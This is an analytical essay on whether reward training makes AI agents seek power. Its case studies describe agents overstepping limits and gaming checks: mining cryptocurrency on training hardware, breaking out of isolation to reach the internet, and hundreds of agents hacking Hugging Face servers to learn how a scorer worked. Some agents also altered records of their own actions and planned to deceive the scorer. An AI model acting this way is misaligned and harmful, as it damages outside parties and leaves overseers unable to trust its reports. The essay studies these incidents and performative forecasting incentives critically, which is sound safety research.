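Most tricks that fool a checker take nothing from anyone outside the task, but the oracle in the old argument took over other people's computers. Two reports about real systems come closest to this. In one, an agent in training used its developers' hardware to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, hundreds of agents attacked a company's servers during a test.

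Both are cases of unauthorised use of computers, but the old argument is specifically that a system will take what helps it earn its reward. A case therefore supports the argument only if what the system took could have helped it do so.

### Mining on the training hardware

ROME is an open model with about 30 billion weights, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba to write code and operate computers. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, while the agent was calling tools and running code. The team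 found from the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

The agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in one case, opened a remote-access connection to an address outside the company. No prompt included instructions to do either, and neither was necessary for the task.

ROME's reinforcement learning gave an attempt a positive reward only if it passed all of the task's unit tests. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests, and it uses up processors and time, so an agent that weighed each step by its effect on the reward should never have mined. The coins could buy computing power, but they would probably come too late to help with a single coding task, and the paper doesn't report that the agent tried to buy anything. The outside connection might have brought in useful information, but the paper doesn't report that either.

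The reward in use at the time is also uncertain. The paper describes the incident in its section on safety data, which the team later used to train ROME. The agent that mined cryptocurrency was therefore probably an earlier version of the released model, and its reward may have differed from the final one.

*Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Side effects" seems more accurate than "instrumental", because the paper doesn't identify any goal that the mining served. Training can reinforce a useless step by accident, since every step in a successful attempt gets credit. ROME's algorithm divides each attempt into chunks that usually end in a tool call, and gives less credit to chunks further from the end. If the discount factor were 0.9 per chunk, a mining step ten chunks before the end of a successful attempt would still get about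 35% of the last chunk's credit. But mining would also appear in failed attempts, so over many attempts training should not tend to increase it.

The model may also have been imitating its training data, which included code and records of people and other models working at a terminal. Mining is a common use of hacked servers, so that data may well have described it. The agent could also have run someone else's program that contained a hidden miner. This would fit the statement that its steps "led to" the traffic, but it fits less well with the paper's description of the outside connection, which the agent opened and used.

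It would help to decide between these explanations if we knew how often the agent mined, whether it passed more often when it did, and whether the model already mined before reinforcement learning. The paper's account of the incident gives no counts and no such comparison. The account is good evidence that an agent in training can misuse the hardware it runs on, but not that the reward caused the misuse. Weak isolation also contributed, since the agent could reach both the processors and the outside network.

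### Missing files

An agent has a much clearer reason to reach outside its task when it lacks something it needs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes several such cases from training runs in May 2026, two months before the attack.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned about the problem for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get onto the internet. On 12 May, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, an agent with internet access used somebody else's access to search for the same file on Hugging Face, which it thought might be the source of the exercise. By 26 May, some agents that were supposed to be offline had reached the internet.

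These cases fit the old argument far better than the mining does. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task, and has a 2% chance of completing it without the file and an 80% chance with it. Getting the file then raises its expected reward by 0.78, enough to justify almost any risk if the agent cared only about this reward. The broken task created most of the incentive. The agent needed the file to do the work properly, so it could have had this incentive even with a perfect checker.

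OpenAI's account of these runs doesn't describe the reward, so it isn't certain that a program checked the results. OpenAI does report that the internal research model behind most of the later attack trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If agents that used these completed more tasks, training would have reinforced reaching outside their tasks, just as it reinforced looking up fixes in *Arctic-SWE*. The dates make this plausible, but the account doesn't compare success rates with and without the outside help.

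### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to obtain a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

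*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

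ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended weakness, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they got the flag and reject it if they hadn't broken in, so they spent much of their joint work trying to make a flag look legitimate. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

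Based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, METR judges that learning about the scorer was a more important aim than finding answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's technical report also mentions that agents expected to find solutions there. METR's reading is more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that no legitimate solution existed, and they had little need for an answer key when they could already produce the flags.

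### A check that did not exist

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up a check on how agents obtained their flags, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The attack therefore couldn't have raised its score, but it could still look worthwhile to an agent that didn't know this.

Suppose an agent with an impossible task is 90% sure that the scorer makes the check. It expects a 10% chance of passing if it submits the flag straight away. If learning about the scorer would give it a 20% chance of getting past the check, its expected chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28:

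| | Submit the flag now | Study the scorer first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent's estimate | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| With the scorer OpenAI used | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* raised this danger for an agent with false beliefs about its room. At OpenAI, the isolation also failed, so the agents could act on their false beliefs.

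The attack also differs from the old argument in that these agents looked for information about the scorer, whereas an oracle rewarded for being right would look for information about the question. Information about the scorer would be useless with a perfect checker, since the only way to pass would be to do the task as intended. It became useful because the agents thought they could pass another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while its technical report describes them as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions fit agents that were trying to pass a test but had stopped following its instructions.

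The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness. By the distinction drawn earlier for tools, the agents acquired something the designers had withheld, rather than using something left open by accident. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents worked for days to get passing scores from a program, although scores in a test don't change the model's weights. Earlier training may have given the model a habit of pursuing a pass on any scored task, or the agents may have been following the test's stated aim too stubbornly. OpenAI's technical report lists both reward hacking and persistence among its lessons for alignment. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from its report which explanation is right.

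### Seven hundred agents, but how many decisions?

The attack is better understood as a few agents' plan that spread through a group than as 700 independent choices, so fewer agents may have been inclined to seek access than the number of attackers suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents were copies of two models, and they read each other's messages and assigned each other work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it directly or through others.

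METR found that agents joined because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Any of these would increase the number of participants even if some agents had no reason of their own to want access to Hugging Face.

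Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, which is surprising if an agent cares only about its own score. But the agents that organised these experiments often looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and pressed some by pointing out that they had already seen a forbidden flag and so had no score to lose. An agent that believed this had almost nothing to lose by taking part. It still gained no score by helping, so its cooperation needs another explanation, such as a trained habit of working with others. A goal of getting high scores for every copy would also explain it, and would be more worrying because the goal would persist even if any one copy were reset or stopped.

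The agents also tried to change the records of their own actions. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and never about deceiving people, but a person who relied on the altered records would still be misled.

METR's account of motives is less certain than its counts of messages. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it. Many of the attackers stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably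 because something outside the test ended their runs, so what they would have submitted is unknown.

### Does reinforcement learning make models more power-seeking?

Neither incident shows whether training on checked answers makes a model more likely to seek power or resources, because there was no similar model without this training to compare against. Yufei He and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with models tuned on people's preferences. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

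The model under test only describes what it would do in each scenario, and a second model judges the description. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its planned actions, including any that people "may not immediately notice", which comes close to requesting a devious answer.

Comparing finished models has a further drawback, since they may differ in size, training data and much else besides the type of reward. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this by following one model through its training. They ran the same scenarios on 16 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. These are the rates for seven of the versions:

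| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example responses | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rises and then falls, but RLVR accounts for only a small part of the rise. Preference tuning added 13 points before RLVR began. The further increase to the peak at step 200 is six scenarios out of 76 and may be chance. The rate was 34.2% 25 steps before the peak, and by step 275 it was back at 38.2%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

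The later fall is larger and steadier, from 29 scenarios after preference tuning to 9 at the end. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight version also ended lower, at 22.4%, down from 35.5% after the imitation stage, though the researchers did not test the versions in between. To check whether the wording of the prompts explained the fall, they labelled prompts that had a harmful tone, had a socially good purpose or presented people as an obstacle. These labels accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

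The 1,024-token limit on responses, which is short for a reasoning model, could explain part of the fall. If the later versions thought for longer, more of their responses would have been cut off before they stated a plan, and the rate would have fallen even if the model's inclinations had stayed the same. The paper doesn't discuss this among its limitations. Running the same versions with a much higher limit would show how much the limit matters.

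Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or protect itself, so later training may only narrow what the model expresses. They warn against treating their result as evidence that models trained with RLVR are broadly safe. The result does count against a simple version of the old prediction, that more training on correct answers steadily makes a model talk more like a power-seeker. But it comes from one family of models and doesn't reproduce He and colleagues' comparison between kinds of training.

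A model with a low rate on such scenarios could also still behave like the agent in OpenAI's May training runs. OpenAI says the tasks in those runs were ordinary ones, about a spreadsheet and a protein database, and that an agent looked for access because a file was missing. In the scenarios, the model has no tools and nothing real to gain.

A better experiment would give tools to several versions of one model, saved at different points in training, and set them a task that needs a missing file. In some attempts, the file would be behind a block that the instructions forbid the model to bypass. In others, the block would protect something equally valuable but useless for the task, such as spare processors. If later versions went after the file more often but left the processors alone, training would have made the model more likely to pursue whatever raises the reward. If they took both, the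 cause would have to be broader than the one in the old argument, as it seems to have been with ROME.

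## Does training on forecasts bring back self-fulfilling answers?

An oracle that makes forecasts may affect the world just by being read, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a network connection to affect anything outside their test. If the oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers who believe it may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the outcome it predicts. Writers on oracles worried that a reward for correct forecasts would favour self-fulfilling ones. Developers now train language models with such a reward, although mostly on events that are already over.

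### A reward for honest probabilities

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes known, which may take months. Developers avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved and hiding the outcome from the model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before betting was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model, which has 14 billion weights, reasoned about the question and answered with a probability.

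The reward is the negative of the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose the model believes that the event has a probability of *q*. If it answers *p*, its expected reward is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 \;=\; -(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

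The last term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the answer doesn't affect it. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating what it believes. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is *strictly proper* because every other answer has a lower expected score. A pass-or-fail reward for naming the likelier outcome gives no such reason for honesty. If the model believes that an event is 70% likely, the two rewards compare as follows:

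| Answer | Expected reward, negative Brier score | Expected reward, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| 90% | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The derivation treats *q* as fixed, whatever the model answers. That is safe for an event in the past.

Some questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, have no list of possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 such questions. The forecasting model gives a name and the probability that the name is right. Under their version of the Brier score, an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01 at best, while an answer with zero confidence gets 0. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence,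 about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added 1 to the reward for a correct name. For a 10% chance, this raises the expected reward to 0.11 without changing which probability is best to report. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. A model rewarded only for correct names became so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always stated zero confidence.

### How the algorithm can distort a proper reward

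A proper reward doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm may change the reward's effect. When Turtel and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

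Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlphaBet* why dividing by the standard deviation matters. All attempts at a question share the same outcome, which affects how widely their rewards spread. Suppose the attempts cluster around 90%, which is also the true probability. If the event happens, they all score close to 0 and differ only slightly. If it doesn't, they score around −0.81, and the differences are nine times as large. Those larger differences should keep the model from becoming overconfident, but the division makes the differences the same size in both cases, so the rare misses count for a ninth of what they should. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes the forecast towards about 99%, and this target rises as the forecast does.

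In their own experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't really searching and reasoning, and suggests stopping training early.

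A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. Events with a 10% probability sometimes happen, and when one does, training reinforces the attempts that rated it most likely, however poor their reasons. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that this can teach models to write reasoning that rationalises whatever happened.

### What the training achieves

Turtel and colleagues tested their best model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each. They had trained it on about 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. Lower is better in both columns:

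| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. *Calibration error* measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. For example, if the events that a model rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, its error on them is 0.1. The trained model was slightly more accurate than o1, a much larger model, but clearly less accurate than the betting market. In a simulation of betting one share on every question, the trained model made $52 on a total stake of $433, mostly on questions where the market was close to 50%.

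These models were given their news, but Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search an archive of articles, read them and run calculations before each forecast. The model forecast the same event on several dates, each time using an archive limited to what had appeared by then. On questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. These scores are higher than those in the table because this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771.

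The researchers then measured separately how much the model gained from finding better evidence and from using evidence better. They gave several readers, including other models, the articles that the model had collected before and after training. The later articles improved the readers' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same evidence, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. Rewarding correct forecasts therefore made the model better at gathering information, as the old argument about oracles would predict, but most of the improvement came from better judgement. All the information was in an archive that the designers had provided for this purpose.

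Training without a search tool can discourage searching. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies articles instead of a search tool. When given tools, the model made 8.3 calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before this training, and its Brier score was slightly worse.

### Outcomes that leak into the question

When a model is trained on past events, the outcome is already on record and may reach the model before it answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained their own answers, although the instructions for writing them forbade this. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact words of the answer removed the rest. Training a model on 30,000 questions without this cleaning made it worse at forecasting, while training on cleaned questions improved it. As with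 copied bug fixes, the reward had favoured spotting the answer, which doesn't help when nobody knows it yet.

Other leaks are harder to see. A search engine limited to old articles may return one that its publisher updated later, and later events may affect how the engine ranks articles. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly archives and included only articles from at least a month before the question resolved.

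The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. Suppose somebody asks in January whether a minister will resign before the end of the year. If a collection of resolved questions includes this one by June, the minister has almost certainly resigned, because the question can't resolve to "no" until the year ends. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions that were originally due to close before they built the collection. They also had OpenAI's o3 look for news that revealed later information. During training they showed the model each question only once, in date order, because with repeated passes it "learns the future". Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their starting model's release, so it couldn't remember the outcomes from pretraining.

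A proper scoring rule does not protect against leaked outcomes. A model that has seen the outcome earns the highest reward by honestly reporting a probability close to 0% or 100%. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward favours both better evidence and honest reporting, but the proof explicitly assumes that no outcome leaks.

### A profit forecast that comes true

The old worry concerned influence in the opposite direction, from the forecast to the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate it with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. If a company would earn *u* when nobody reads the forecast, and people read a forecast of *o*, it earns

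$$0.7u + 0.6o$$

For a company that would have earned 6, these are the results of different forecasts:

| Published forecast | Actual profit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.17 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.36 |

The forecast of 6 would have been right if nobody had read it, but an oracle rewarded for accuracy would give 10.5, which comes exactly true because people read it. Nobody has lied in this example, and the company is better off. But the oracle's reward depends only on the error, so it would favour a forecast of ruin if that came true more reliably than a forecast of growth.

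### When the answer can affect its own reward

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to find such incentives. A *causal influence diagram* has nodes for the system's decision, parts of its environment, and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an *intervention incentive* on a node if controlling that node would let it get more reward.

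They prove that, once the arrows bringing the system information it has no use for are removed, the diagram allows an incentive to control a node exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that node to the reward. For a question-answering system, the state of the world determines whether the answer is correct, and so determines the reward. The system could therefore always gain from controlling the world, but it has no means of doing so unless someone reads the answer. A reader adds an arrow from the answer to the world, which lets the system use its answer to influence the outcome.

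The diagram shows where an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. If the 0.6 in the company example were 0.0006, the forecast would have almost no effect on the profit, but the arrows would be the same.

### Two designs for a safer oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a random draw triggers an *erasure*, which hides the answer from everyone. For a true value *F*, an answer *o* and a proper scoring rule *S*, the reward is

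$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *I* with the subscript *E* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to state what the oracle expects to happen if nobody reads its answer, which is 6 in the company example.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. By their formula, a published forecast of *u* leads to a profit of 1.3*u*, so actual profits are 30% higher than a perfectly trained network predicts. The design is therefore less accurate when readers have much influence on the outcome. Sometimes a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is still more useful. For example, an engineer deciding whether to repair a bridge wants to know whether it will fail if nobody acts.

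People also have to stop pursuing a question after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle, the first will predict what happens after they have read the second's answer.

The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of safe answers. People always read its answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. For instance, it might predict which of five companies' shares will do best over the coming week, and earn 1 if its pick comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0. The short list prevents the oracle from talking people into releasing it, but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Investors may buy the shares because the oracle picked them, and a "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail could start a run on it.

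Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely as soon as the oracle predicts it. If the list has to contain many answers, it is risky to split the question between two oracles that each choose half of the answer, unless designers can score and shut down the first before asking the second. Two halves that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

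### Past events as unread forecasts

Training on resolved questions resembles the erasures of a counterfactual oracle. When the model gives its probability, the event is over, so no reader can change the outcome that decides the reward. After training, people read the forecasts but the model receives no reward for them. The main arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Can the answer affect the outcome? | Does the outcome affect the reward? |
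|---|---|---|
| Oracle whose published answers earn reward | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Language model training on past events | No | Yes |
| The same model in use, with its weights frozen | Yes | No |
| Training on live events with published forecasts | Yes | Yes |

Developers got this protection by accident, because they chose past events to avoid waiting for outcomes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues conclude that a system trained on outcomes it couldn't affect keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even after people start to rely on them. Such a forecaster would tend to make the same mistake as the counterfactual oracle, predicting a profit of 6 for a company whose profit rises to 7.8 because of the forecast.

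The resemblance is imperfect because an erased question comes from a world where nobody has read the oracle's forecast, whereas people did read many past forecasts, including Polymarket's own prices. A model can learn from such cases that widely believed forecasts often come true, even though training on past events doesn't reward it for using this knowledge to influence anything.

### Live questions, tools and retraining

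Live questions bring back part of the danger. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered 500 new questions each evening about events due by the following day. The system stored the forecasts, collected the outcomes the next evening, and updated the models with the negative Brier score as the reward. All three became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training. Outcomes can't leak in this set-up, but the models could still copy the odds from betting websites.

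But the events are still open when the models answer, so the protection now depends on nobody acting on the forecasts. Han, Zhang and colleagues describe a training loop that stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Publishing or trading on the forecasts before then would give the answers a way to influence the outcomes that determine the reward. How much this matters depends on the question. One of their questions is about the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day, which no forecast will change. Another is about which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and a speaker who had seen the forecast could easily make it right or wrong.

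Tools could let a model affect the event it forecasts, even if nobody reads the forecast. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, an honest forecast has an expected reward of −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If the model could send a message that raised the chance to 95%, and forecast 95%, its expected reward would be −0.0475, a gain of about 0.19. Lowering the chance to 5% and forecasting 5% would bring the same gain. The model is rewarded for making the event more predictable, in whichever direction is easier, and the gain is largest when the event is most uncertain. The search tools in *AlphaBet* and *FutureWorld* are for finding and reading information, but an agent with an email account or money to invest could do more to influence events.

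Self-fulfilling forecasts can also arise when each training run uses only past events. Suppose that a developer publishes a model's forecasts, waits a year, and trains the next version on what happened. The first version predicts a profit of 6 and the company earns 7.8. The second version learns from this and predicts 7.8 for a similar company, which earns 8.88. If the developer keeps retraining, the forecasts approach 10.5, the one forecast that would come exactly true. Training never rewards a model for changing an outcome, but each version learns from outcomes that the previous version's forecasts influenced.

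### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do. They write *f*(*p*) for the probability of the event after the forecaster announces *p*. A forecast *p* is a *fixed point* if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it.

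Their example is a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Working out the expected Brier score for these and two other forecasts shows which of them the reward favours:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
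|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, and making that forecast makes a run almost certain. The forecast is slightly dishonest, because the forecaster knows that the bank has a 5.4% chance of surviving. It is also far worse for the bank than the honest forecast of 10%. A forecaster limited to fixed points would still have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both score the same.

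Weak influence distorts forecasts too. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best forecast (unless it is 0% or 100%) satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

where *f*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the forecast. The error is therefore larger when the forecast has more influence and when it is further from 50%. Suppose that each 10 points added to the forecast make the event 2 points likelier, and that 70% is the only fixed point. The best forecast for the score is then about 77%, although the event's probability after that forecast is only about 71%.

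Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the only fixed point isn't the best forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both best and honest. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

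They do find a partial remedy for questions with two possible outcomes. If the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Other training methods also lead to fixed points or close to them. One is repeated retraining, as in the company example, where each version treats the observed outcomes as given. The forecasts are then accurate, but which fixed point the forecaster reaches may depend on chance or the starting point. In the bank example, repeated retraining would settle at 10% if it started from a forecast of 50%, and at 90% if it started from 70%.

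*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, which can reveal after the event whether an expert misreported. Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in this model, whereas strictly proper rules do not. The method requires somebody who can carry out the audit, such as a court that can obtain a bank's documents.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete to predict what would follow from each action a decision maker might take, with each one's gain equal to the others' loss. Ordinarily, a forecaster could raise its score by steering the decision towards an action with predictable results. But if its reward is its score minus that of an equally good rival, predictable results raise both scores equally and its reward stays at zero. The paper proves that such competition removes the incentive to influence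 the choice, and that no other kind of joint scoring does.

Group-relative training on live questions may do something similar by accident. All attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome, and training favours an attempt only if it scores above the group's average. If publishing one attempt's forecast made the event more predictable, similar attempts would score better too, and the comparison would cancel most of the gain. An algorithm that compared each forecast's score with a separately learned expected score would leave the gain in place. This follows from the formulas, but there seem to be no experiments on it. Group-relative training wouldn't prevent the slow drift through retraining.

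### Has a trained forecaster done this?

Published forecasts can change events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that schedule. The same report argues that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development.

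*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows the effect on a small scale. In its experiment, 201 people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose when it always predicted two boxes, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Its policy was fixed, so the rise came entirely from people adapting their behaviour. The researchers point out that an observer might take the rising accuracy as a sign that the AI was improving.

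Evidence that a forecaster learns to exploit its influence on outcomes comes only from toy models. *Joint Scoring Rules* reports experiments in a simple environment that rewards influencing the outcome. Models trained to compete didn't learn to influence it. Competition also removed this behavior from a model that had already learned it, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did. The behavior may therefore persist after the reward for it is gone, which is a reason to be careful with even a short period of training on published forecasts.

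There appears to be no published case of a language model that learned to steer events through its forecasts. This is weak reassurance, because current training methods give models little opportunity to learn to do so. Turtel and colleagues trained on past events, and their trades were hypothetical. *AlphaBet* also trains on past events, and *FutureWorld* trained small models for only eight days.

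A developer who wanted to train on live, published forecasts could withhold a random share of them from all readers, as the counterfactual oracle's erasures do. If the published forecasts were more accurate than the withheld ones, readers would probably be helping them come true. Basing the reward only on the withheld forecasts would also remove the incentive to influence readers, though the model would learn from fewer questions. Withholding forecasts would not stop a forecaster with the right tools from influencing the event directly.

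## Do these models pursue right answers, pursue reward, or follow habits?

A forecasting model with an email account could earn more reward by helping to cause the event it predicted. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and its reward is only indirect evidence of those. The classical argument about oracles assumes that the oracle pursues reward. Training on checked answers doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely.

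Such training could produce a model that wants right answers, a model that wants reward or at least a pass, or a model that has habits that worked in training and no such aim. "Wants" is shorthand here for reliably choosing actions that bring something about, even in new situations, and implies nothing about feelings. Outside ordinary training, these models would behave differently:

| Situation | Wants right answers | Wants reward or a pass | Follows habits |
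|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the answer | Works as carefully as before | Stops trying, or guesses how somebody might check | Does what worked in training, whether or not it helps |
| The checker accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one | Gives the right answer | Gives the answer that passes | Gives whichever answer its usual method produces |
| Useful resources lie outside the task | Takes them if they make the answer more reliable | Takes them if they make a pass more likely, and also looks for information about the checker | Takes them only if this resembles something that earned reward |

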